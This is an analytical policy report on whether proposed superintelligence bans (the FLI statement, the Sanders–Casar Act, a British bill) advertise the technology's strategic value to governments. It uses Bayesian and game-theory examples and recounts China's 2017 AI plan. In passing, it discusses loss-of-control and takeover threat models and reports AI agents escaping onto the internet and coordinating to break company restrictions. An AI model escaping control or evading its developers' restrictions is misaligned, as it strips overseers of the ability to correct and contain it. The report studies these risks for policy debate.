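# Whether Prohibiting Superintelligence Advertises Its Strategic Value to States

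## The proposed bans and the objection that they advertise

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses human cognitive ability in nearly all fields. It is still theoretical. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places it beyond even artificial general intelligence, which is also theoretical and would match human reasoning. Many leading AI companies still name superintelligence as their goal. Since October 2025, campaigners, and then legislators in the United States and Britain, have asked for a superintelligence ban, a law or treaty that would prohibit developing it either permanently or until stated conditions are met. One objection is that such a ban would advertise the technology. Governments that had paid it little attention would learn that serious people think it powerful enough to outlaw, and would start their own programmes.

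In September 2026 President Trump announced that US government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. An American official may therefore use the term for an ordinary chatbot. The proposed bans cover only AI that surpasses people, and this report uses "superintelligence" in that sense.

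### Why some people want it prohibited

The main reason for the proposed bans is loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the control of everyone, including the state that built it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain this fear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A modern AI's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated training process. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights how the system will act in situations unlike its training, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. People can recover from a weak system's mistakes, but a system much more capable than they are might pursue a goal incompatible with human survival, and they would have no way to take back control. Scher and colleagues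 think this would plausibly end in human extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if someone develops AI able to outperform humans at all tasks.

They also give other reasons, including misuse by terrorists, mass unemployment, and capabilities that undermine nuclear deterrence and tempt states to strike first. Which reason they give matters a good deal to the objection, because no defence ministry wants a machine it cannot control, but one might want a machine that could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent.

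### The proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its one-sentence operative text calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The operative sentence does not specify a penalty, which country should go first, or who would judge whether the conditions hold. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, said that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the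 usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The list of signatories bears on the objection as much as the text does, because foreign ministries can read it too. It includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the announcement, leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years, and 64% of Americans in one poll wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The preamble, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by the blogger thezvi, gives the aim as "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, which means that everyone knows about this opposition and knows that everyone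 else knows.

Scher and colleagues started from the statement and drafted a possible international prohibition. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, and require any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI and the American technological lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

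Within months of the statement, a March 2026 draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted it in support of a moratorium on new AI data centres. On 3 September Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day.

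Unlike the institute's statement, the Act would make the ban permanent. Its definition of superintelligence changed during those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have banned an AI that was only as good as people. The press release for the bill as introduced, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". It also covers any AI able to "destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government", which could include an AI that is worse than people at many things.

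The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

The permanent ban comes with a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, which the House bill generally defines as any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. According to a summary of the bill in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department had its full staff and had issued safety rules. Scher and colleagues put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than half the bill's threshold and four times their own.

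According to The Standard, people who recklessly break some of the bill's rules could face a fine and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from working in the AI industry for a decade. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, likens the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop other countries from building it.

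Neither bill has become law. S. 5493 went to the Senate's commerce committee and H.R. 10538 to the House's oversight committee. At the time, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the proposal unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders called for the pause and the ban again in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026. Bills lapse when a Congress ends. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

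*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in Time magazine, reported that a British bill had the same aim by early September 2026. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support legislation prohibiting superintelligence and to pursue an international agreement against it. The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. One supporter of the British effort, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, called superintelligent AI "a threat to our national security" that a truly sovereign country could not allow anyone to develop. A commentary in The Jakarta Post treats this kind of language as the most important development, arguing that governments grow readier to restrict the industry, whatever the economic cost, once AI safety becomes a matter for defence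 and security agencies. That may be right, but those who object that bans advertise superintelligence start from the same observation and expect the defence agencies to want the technology.

### The objection

The objection is a prediction about what happens in a state that has money and engineers but no superintelligence programme after a defence ministry official reads the institute's statement and then the Act.

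1. The ban gets her attention. She may have met the word before, but now a US senator and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs stand behind it.
2. Attention turns into belief. People do not go to such trouble to outlaw something useless or impossible, she reasons, so those who know the field must think superintelligence feasible, near and very powerful.
3. Belief turns into fear. If the technology brings a decisive advantage, a military or economic lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals, then coming second is intolerable, and she cannot be sure that her rivals would obey a ban.
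4. Fear turns into a budget. Her ministry asks for chips, researchers and secrecy. Rivals notice and do the same.

This report calls the resulting rise in a state's interest the advertising effect. The term covers only interest caused by the attempt to prohibit superintelligence, so it does not apply if the ministry would have bought the chips anyway.

The sponsors' wording supports the objection. The Act describes what it forbids partly by its power to overthrow the US government, and the sponsors compare the Act's penalties to those for nuclear weapons. In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI". This implies that humans could use superintelligence as a weapon, and a government official is likely to count her own government among the right humans to do so.

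Timing also supports the objection, because a campaign for a ban attracts publicity from the first day but restrains no one until a law or treaty comes into force. S. 5493 has been in the headlines since September 2026 and has not yet prevented any training. If it never passes, its main effect may be the publicity.

The objection does not depend on many governments reacting. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimate that even a pact between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. Each additional state that wants the technology makes a ban that has to cover every capable state harder to negotiate and police.

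The objection is most troubling when it comes from someone who agrees that superintelligence might kill everyone and therefore thinks it reckless to describe its strategic value to people who could pay to build it.

The objection looks weakest at the step from attention to belief. Advocates of a ban claim both that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and that nobody, including its builders, could control it. The objection holds only if the official accepts the claim about power and discounts the claim about control. She might well do that if she sees control as a problem her own engineers can solve. But if she believes both claims, she has a reason to support the ban and to press her rivals to accept it.

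A coincidence of dates can also be mistaken for evidence that a proposed ban advertises superintelligence's value. On 22 September, after Sanders and Casar had announced their Act and a day before they unveiled the text, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call notes that he was framing AI as a race "once again", and he was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

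### The sceptics' version

Some people who doubt that superintelligence is coming at all argue that a ban would advertise something that does not exist. By outlawing superintelligence, a legislature would make it seem real, and governments would then spend money and quarrel over it.

The worry behind this objection predates the current proposals. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) addressed talk of superintelligence in general, not a ban. He observed that such talk had already reached the British prime minister, the US president and the UN Security Council. He argued that its urgency "positions AI as a national security issue" and moves decisions into forums such as the National Security Council and the G7, which tend to focus on great-power competition. He also feared that belief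 in an imminent superintelligence could lead Washington to restrict China's access to semiconductors more than the benefits would justify.

That is close to the objector's argument, but his evidence supports only part of it. The results he could point to in 2023 were a British summit on AI safety and voluntary commitments by AI companies. He was only predicting the harsher measures against China. He gave no example of a state that set out to build superintelligence because someone had warned against it.

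His technical doubts are also dated. He wrote that AI systems gave unreliable answers to simple prompts and that their apparent autonomy usually turned out to depend on humans. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own in July 2026 and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. That falls well short of superintelligence, but officials who take the subject seriously now have more evidence than company marketing.

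The sceptic and the frightened objector also disagree about the harm. The frightened objector expects the extra money to bring an uncontrollable system closer, while the sceptic expects it to be wasted and sees the lasting damage as a worse rivalry between the United States and China. O'Shaughnessy proposed that leaders concentrate on the problems AI already causes. That would not satisfy someone who believes superintelligence is dangerous, who must ask whether campaigners could seek a ban in a way that does less to advertise superintelligence's strategic value.

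### What a judge of the objection has to settle

The questions come in this order, since the answer to each affects how much the next one matters.

1. What should a government infer from a ban, when the people who propose it also say that nobody could control the result?
2. What did governments already believe before October 2025? A state that was already convinced had little left to learn.
3. Can attention do harm even when the idea is public knowledge, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "attention hazard" implies?
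4. When states or campaigners tried to prohibit earlier weapons, where did interest seem to rise?
5. Where did it fall, or stay as it was?
6. What have governments done since the ban calls, and would they have done it anyway?
7. If some advertising effect remains, how far can the wording, the messenger and the timing of a ban reduce it?

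## What a government would infer from a ban, step by step

The defence ministry official has read the institute's statement and the Act, and she has to decide how far they should change her mind. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, which turns her prior belief (the probability she gave a claim before seeing the evidence) into a posterior belief (the probability she should give it afterwards). The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A wet pavement is good evidence of rain, but it is hardly evidence at all if street cleaners hose the pavement every morning.

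Here the evidence is a prominent campaign for a superintelligence ban. "Superintelligence is powerful" is too vague a claim to test against it, because a powerful machine could be either a prize or a disaster for the state that builds it. So she weighs three hypotheses:

- D, for decisive: superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, and its builder could control it.
- U, for uncontrollable: superintelligence would be powerful, but its builder could not control it and would lose along with everyone else.
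- N, for nothing special: superintelligence is impossible, or too far off to matter, or no more important than other software.

### A doubtful state

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the inference works and are not estimates of what any ministry believes.

Suppose the official starts out doubtful, with 0.7 on N, 0.2 on D and 0.1 on U. She then estimates how likely a prominent ban campaign would be in each case. She says 0.6 if superintelligence is uncontrollable, because many experts would be frightened. She says 0.4 if it is decisive and controllable, because some people would still campaign out of fear of war or because they had misjudged the control problem. She says 0.1 if it is nothing special. To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior by the matching estimate and divides by the sum of the three products, so that the results add up to 1.

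| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a campaign | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (decisive, controllable) | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| U (uncontrollable) | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| N (nothing special) | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Her belief in D has nearly doubled, which is what the objector fears. Her belief in U has nearly tripled. To see whether she now wants to build, she needs to put a value on each outcome. Say that building pays +10 under D and −1 under N, where the ministry has merely wasted its money. Under U it pays −L, where L is how bad losing control would be. Not building pays 0. The appeal of building is the average of these payoffs, weighted by her beliefs:

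- Before the campaign: 0.2 × 10 − 0.1 × L − 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 − 0.1L
- After the campaign: 3.48 − 0.29L

The campaign makes building more appealing to her if she sets L, how bad losing control would be, below about 11.7, and less appealing if she sets it higher. At L = 5, which treats loss of control as a bad accident, the appeal rises from 0.8 to 2.05. At L = 30, it falls from −1.7 to −5.1.

Building can become more appealing without changing the official's decision. In this example the campaign never turns a losing project into a winning one, because building had positive value for any L below 13 before the campaign and has it only for L below about 12.2 afterwards. But ministries have other uses for their money. If a project must be worth at least 1.5 to get funded, the official with L = 5 would have refused before the campaign and will agree after it. The advertising effect therefore does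 harm when superintelligence was narrowly losing to other projects for funding.

### A state that already believes

Suppose an official in another country was already convinced that superintelligence would be powerful, with 0.6 on D, 0.3 on U and 0.1 on N. She sees the same campaign and uses the same chances. Her belief in D falls to 0.56, her belief in U rises to 0.42, and her belief in N falls almost to zero. The appeal of building falls from 5.9 − 0.3L to 5.56 − 0.42L for every L of zero or more. If she puts L at 15, the appeal falls from 1.4 to −0.7, so she would have built before the campaign but not after it.

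The campaign makes both officials more pessimistic about control. Each began by thinking D twice as likely as U and ends by thinking it only a third more likely. The doubtful official's belief in D still rises, because so much probability moves out of N that some of it goes to D. The convinced official gave N almost no probability to begin with. The advertising effect therefore depends heavily on what governments already believed, which the next section covers.

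Repetition matters for the same reason. The doubtful official has already given up much of her belief in N, so a second campaign, if it were independent of the first, would make building more appealing to her only if she put L below about 3.6. The institute's statement and the Act are not independent, because Sanders's office was quoting the statement months before it announced the bill.

These results depend mostly on the assumption that a campaign is likelier under U than under D. If the officials instead think people campaign harder against a usable weapon than against an uncontrollable one, the 0.6 and the 0.4 are swapped. The campaign then makes building more appealing to the doubtful official for any L up to about 49. For the convinced official, the probability of D rises from 0.60 to 0.73, and building becomes more appealing however large L is. An objector arguing that a ban would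 advertise superintelligence even to convinced governments has to defend something like that swap.

### Who is asking for the ban

The official could have good reasons to swap the numbers, or change them in some other way, once she asks who wants the ban and what they would lose under it.

A foreign official may think that campaign groups would campaign even if there were nothing to fear, because that is their purpose. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs one such group, ControlAI, describes swarms of AI systems that "could overpower governments and their national security institutions". After reading many such warnings, the official might raise the chance of a campaign under N from 0.1 to 0.3. Her belief in D then rises only from 0.20 to 0.23, and her belief in U rises to 0.17 instead of 0.29, so her suspicion weakens the warning as well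 as the advertising.

Companies face the same suspicion. When AI firms pleaded for regulation in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance called their plea a Trojan horse, according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). He seems to have doubted the firms' motives more than the danger, since Miotti quotes him telling AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

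The signature of Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, is harder to dismiss. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, talked to many of the statement's first signatories. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate, he said that loss of control was central for Mullen, who regarded the overthrow of the US government as a security threat whether a foreign power or a superintelligence did it. A foreign official who sees Mullen's name on the list without his reasons might guess that a former chairman worries mostly about weapons, and take his signature as evidence for D.

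A state that is behind may instead demand a ban to stop a rival from extending its lead, and would want this most if it thought superintelligence decisive and controllable. This is the strongest argument for swapping the 0.6 and the 0.4. Britain could attract this suspicion. The bill that Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September 2026 would, as Miotti describes it, require Britain to champion a worldwide ban. Because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, a suspicious official in Washington or Beijing could conclude that Britain was asking others to give up more than it would itself.

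A leader that gives up its own lead is in the opposite position. Renunciation, a state's public decision to give up a weapon whether or not others do the same, makes little sense for a leader that thinks the weapon decisive and controllable. The official might put the chance of renunciation at 0.1 under D, 0.6 under U and 0.1 under N. Her probability for D then falls from 0.20 to 0.13, and building becomes less appealing whatever L is. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their treaty, but that loss is also what would make an American signature persuasive. The official would need some assurance that the leader had stopped, because a leader that renounced the weapon publicly but kept a secret programme would give up very little.

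| Whom the official sees behind the ban | Chance under D, U, N (invented) | D after (from 0.20) | U after (from 0.10) | Building gains appeal if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.29 | L is below 11.7 |
| A group that campaigns against many things | 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | L is below 5.4 |
| A laggard hoping to freeze a rival's lead | 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.17 | L is below about 49 |
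| A leader giving up its own lead | 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.40 | never |

Sanders does not fit neatly into any row. He comes from the leading state and stresses loss of control, describing superintelligence in a post quoted by Axios as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control". But he is one senator in a country whose president opposes restraint, and the United States has given up nothing until Congress passes the Act. The Act would be much stronger evidence for U as a law than as a bill. Even then, a rival might see its export controls as an attempt to protect the American lead.

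### Whether a state that understood the danger would race

Supporters of a ban reply that if superintelligence would kill its builder, no state that understands this has any reason to build it, so advertising its power does no harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer, "Not if they understand the threat," and describe the contest as a race to suicide. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. He thinks this shared interest may be governments' surest basis for cooperation.

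The reply is right that nothing a campaigner says about the power of superintelligence will tempt an official who has worked through the argument and believes U. But it depends on officials understanding the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who expect a country to defect are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that a state with those beliefs might be reckless enough to try. With the payoffs in the worked example, the appeal of building at those odds is 9.5 − 0.05L, which stays above zero until L reaches 190. An official who believed those odds would refuse only if she thought extinction was more than 19 times as bad as victory is good. Yudkowsky and Soares say the odds are badly wrong, and they may be right, but she will act on the odds she believes.

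Their example of North Korea does not help them much. They point out that it has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. But it built them in defiance of international law, and a ban on superintelligence has to stop anyone from building it.

RUSI's commentary has a similar weakness. Browne writes that developers would be handing control of "the most powerful weapon the world has ever seen to the weapon itself". He is warning about losing control, but a hurried reader in a defence ministry may notice only "most powerful weapon". He also recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and went ahead. He argues that today's scientists have done no calculation that offers similar reassurance. An official could instead remember that scientists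 once warned of the end of the world and the bomb worked as designed.

One version of the reply requires the official to accept less. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that anyone who wants a race must believe superintelligence would overwhelm a superpower's armed forces, including its nuclear deterrent, and must therefore accept that a superintelligence out of control would be just as dangerous to its builder. They add that superintelligence could bring such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because rivals would otherwise keep up or intervene, and that loss of control is, in theory, most likely when growth is very fast. In the worked example, the official cannot raise the payoff under D without also raising L and the probability of U.

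Katzke and Futerman also think that building superintelligence would benefit a state less than it seems. A rival that understood the threat might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. If the project succeeded, whoever controlled the machine would hold enormous power at home, which in a democracy could destroy the system the project was meant to defend. (A dictator might welcome that power.) They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the others do and races only because it expects them to race.

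Some advocates of restraint assume that states are rational and well informed, and they note that a state unaware of superintelligence's military advantage would have no motive to race. This is close to the objection to a ban, since a campaign for one might make such a state aware of the advantage. Whether the state then raced would depend largely on whether it learned about the danger at the same time.

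Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put numbers on the trust dilemma, and their model supplies something that the worked example leaves out, a rival. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that hits both sides. What each state does depends mainly on the size of that catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely. (On that scale, a catastrophe exactly as bad as victory is good corresponds to L = 10.)

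Their formulas give these results for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, when there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. If the catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, both states race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each prefers a pause but needs to trust the other to pause too. If that doubt is twice as great, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

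A ban campaign can therefore make a government either more or less willing to pause. A government that becomes more certain superintelligence is possible will need a greater fear of catastrophe before it pauses, but the campaign may also increase that fear. The objector expects governments to be persuaded that superintelligence is possible and to ignore the warning about catastrophe. Supporters of a ban hope governments will believe both and be afraid enough to pause.

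The model also counts against the cynical view of laggards. A state far enough ahead to have a 73% chance of winning will join a mutual pause once the catastrophe is about 0.4 times as bad as victory is good. The laggard won't join until that ratio reaches about 2.8, because it can overtake a leader that has paused. A laggard that sincerely asked for a pause would therefore have to fear the catastrophe more than the leader does. The cynical view holds only if the laggard expects to cheat or to use the ban to catch up.

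This is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the statement. It also assumes that both states know how much harm a catastrophe would do, whereas the objection is about what states believe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that differing beliefs could change the results and leave that question for later work.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they give reasons to expect some governments to race anyway. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat. They also discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who saw the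 danger itself as a reason to race, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make superintelligence safe. An official who agrees with him believes U about her careless rivals and D about her own engineers, so more warnings about loss of control could make her keener to build superintelligence first.

Rendall and colleagues also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Like the doubtful official, these policymakers put most of their belief on N, so a campaign has the most room to change their minds. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an AI race takes hold. But that risk comes from people who talk about winning, and a ban campaign adds to it only if governments interpret the campaign as more of that talk.

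Yudkowsky and Soares have a fallback for leaders who are not persuaded by argument. If the United States, China, Russia and several other powers believed that their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, they could threaten any state that tried, with military force if necessary. This would make building it less attractive even to an official certain of D. But the threat would not exist until the coalition formed, and the objection is mainly about the years before then.

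### Effects that are easy to mistake for advertising

Governments may spend more on AI after a ban, or take more control of it, even if they learned nothing from the ban about the value of superintelligence.

One possible cause is that governments move money into work the ban permits. Every serious proposal leaves a good deal of AI work legal. Miotti says that ControlAI's draft bill would prohibit superintelligence but allow AI development for defence and competitiveness to continue, and Scher and colleagues would keep today's AI applications available. A ministry that had set money aside for superintelligence could spend it on permitted military AI instead. Its AI budget might even grow while its interest in superintelligence shrank. Some supporters of a ban would count that as success. In Shapira's debate, Tegmark distinguished a race for dominance, which he thinks a country wins with tools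 it can control, from a "suicide race" to release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

Substitution can still undermine a ban. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a state that spent heavily on permitted algorithm research could develop superintelligence without ever being attracted to the idea. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips.

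Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries instead that a ban would hand development to governments. The institute's ban would last until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe. In Shapira's debate, Ball argued that speculation can't settle that question, so someone would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence in a constrained setting. Only a specially sanctioned group could do so legally, which he said would create a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, he called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He notes elsewhere that governments already have armies and police, and his main fear is tyranny, more than defeat by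 China.

Ball's outcome could follow even if no official anywhere changed her mind about superintelligence, because the law itself would concentrate the work. It also depends on a detail of the law. thezvi reports Ball as saying that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said that people should never build superintelligence, and that the "until proven safe" condition was what concerned him. On that reasoning the objection applies to the institute's conditional ban and has much less force against the permanent ban in the Act. (The blogger doubts that Ball would really have kept quiet.)

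Tegmark answered that private companies could keep building, as drug makers do, but would have to satisfy independent experts before releasing anything. That avoids a single sanctioned builder, but a company would still need permission to build something dangerous enough to test. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* from If Anyone Builds It compares a ban to nuclear arms treaties, which did not lead to totalitarianism. The comparison is reassuring about police powers, but it does not settle who would do the research needed to lift a conditional ban.

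The two effects could also reinforce each other. If a government banned everyone else from developing superintelligence but kept its own laboratory, officials abroad would have strong evidence that it believed D.

### Three tests for real cases

Later sections cover weapons that states or campaigners tried to prohibit, and what governments have done since October 2025. An example supports the objection to the extent that it passes three tests.

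1. Did interest rise after the ban? The date to use is when the campaign became public, and the interest must be in the prohibited thing itself. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report of 4 October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The institute had not yet published its statement, so the statement cannot have caused that talk. Word counts are also unreliable here, given the new American use of the term for all AI. Programmes, budgets and staff are better measures.

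2. Did decision-makers cite the ban? The best evidence would be a minute, a budget request or a memoir in which an official said that the attempt to prohibit a weapon had persuaded her of its value. Its absence proves less, since military programmes are often secret and officials do not always give their real reasons. An official who mentions a ban only to argue against it does not count, because she may have wanted the technology long before.

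3. Do rival causes explain the rise as well? Interest can follow a ban because both followed something else, such as a successful test or a rival's new programme. September 2026 is a difficult month to read for this reason. Axios notes that Sanders announced his plans on the same day that OpenAI released Astra, a model whose power, according to the company's president, might qualify it as artificial general intelligence. Within about ten days an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about superintelligence, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. A ministry that asked for more money that month had at least four things to react to, and the timing alone cannot show which of them moved it.

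## What governments already believed before the ban calls

How far the objection holds depends on which governments were still doubtful about superintelligence when the institute published its statement on 22 October 2025.

By 2025, leaders in many countries had called AI vital to national power, but most of them meant AI in general. A government that expected a decisive advantage from superintelligence would presumably also have funded its development.

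### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player. Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national AI plan. Under the plan, China aimed to catch up with American research by 2020 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

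Quartz relays a New York Times report in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the defeats in the matches played a role in the plan. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology, explains why soldiers might have cared. Go roughly resembles warfare in its strategy and tactics, so a program that wins at Go suggests that another could help command an army.

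Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, says in the same article that Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped after Lee's defeat and again when the Obama White House published three reports on AI later in 2016. Some Chinese policymakers concluded from the reports that the United States was far ahead of them in seeing AI's strategic value. Kania adds that the reports got more attention in China than in the United States. *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an op-ed in Foreign Policy, found the same recommendations in the American reports and the Chinese plan, including long-term research funding, cooperation with private companies and a trained workforce.

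This episode supports part of the objection. Chinese officials read a rival's documents, inferred that the rival valued a technology, and gave it a higher priority. They also inferred too much. Kania says they took the reports as a sign that Washington was about to launch a major national strategy, which had not quite happened by 2019. People in Beijing would also read about a ban backed by prominent Americans, since Chinese government reports on AI frequently cite American security think tanks, according to one such think tank, CNAS (2019). But the White House reports recommended AI, so the episode doesn't show what Chinese officials would have inferred if the White House had tried to prohibit it.

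The influence of the matches and the reports is also easy to overstate. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) lists Chinese strategies from May and July 2015 that covered robotics, semiconductors and the use of AI in new services. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, two months after Lee lost, which left little time to draft a national plan from scratch. According to New America, the government was building on a surge of private investment that had begun well before it set any targets.

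Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, find that much of the motive for the plan was domestic. The science ministry was losing influence and wanted something important to run. The government hoped that AI would contain the health costs of an ageing population, improve traffic in the big cities and make officials more accountable. Modernising the army was one aim among many. Creemers compares the plan to a list for Santa and says it was not a moonshot because it had no single clear objective.

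Jamestown Foundation's *Technological Entanglement?* is consistent with both accounts. It lists the earlier plans, then says that AI appears to have become a top-level priority in response to AlphaGo and concerns about American intentions. The shocks of 2016 seem to have raised the priority of work that was already under way.

None of this concerned superintelligence. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), Pan Yunhe, an engineer who later headed the plan's advisory committee, included AlphaGo among the breakthroughs that had raised expectations of AI. In the same paragraph he mentioned famous scientists' warnings that fully developed AI could end the human race. He did not conclude that China should build such AI. He thought AI was unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years, and he recommended smart cities, autonomous vehicles and systems that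 combine people with machines.

### Whether Beijing wanted general AI

The evidence since then is harder to interpret, partly because of a translation problem. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI, which is any system that does more than one kind of task. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a fictional debate between a believer and a sceptic written in early 2025, reports that an article in the party newspaper soon explained the phrase as general-purpose AI. The believer replies that everybody was talking about AGI after ChatGPT, so the leaders must at least have discussed it.

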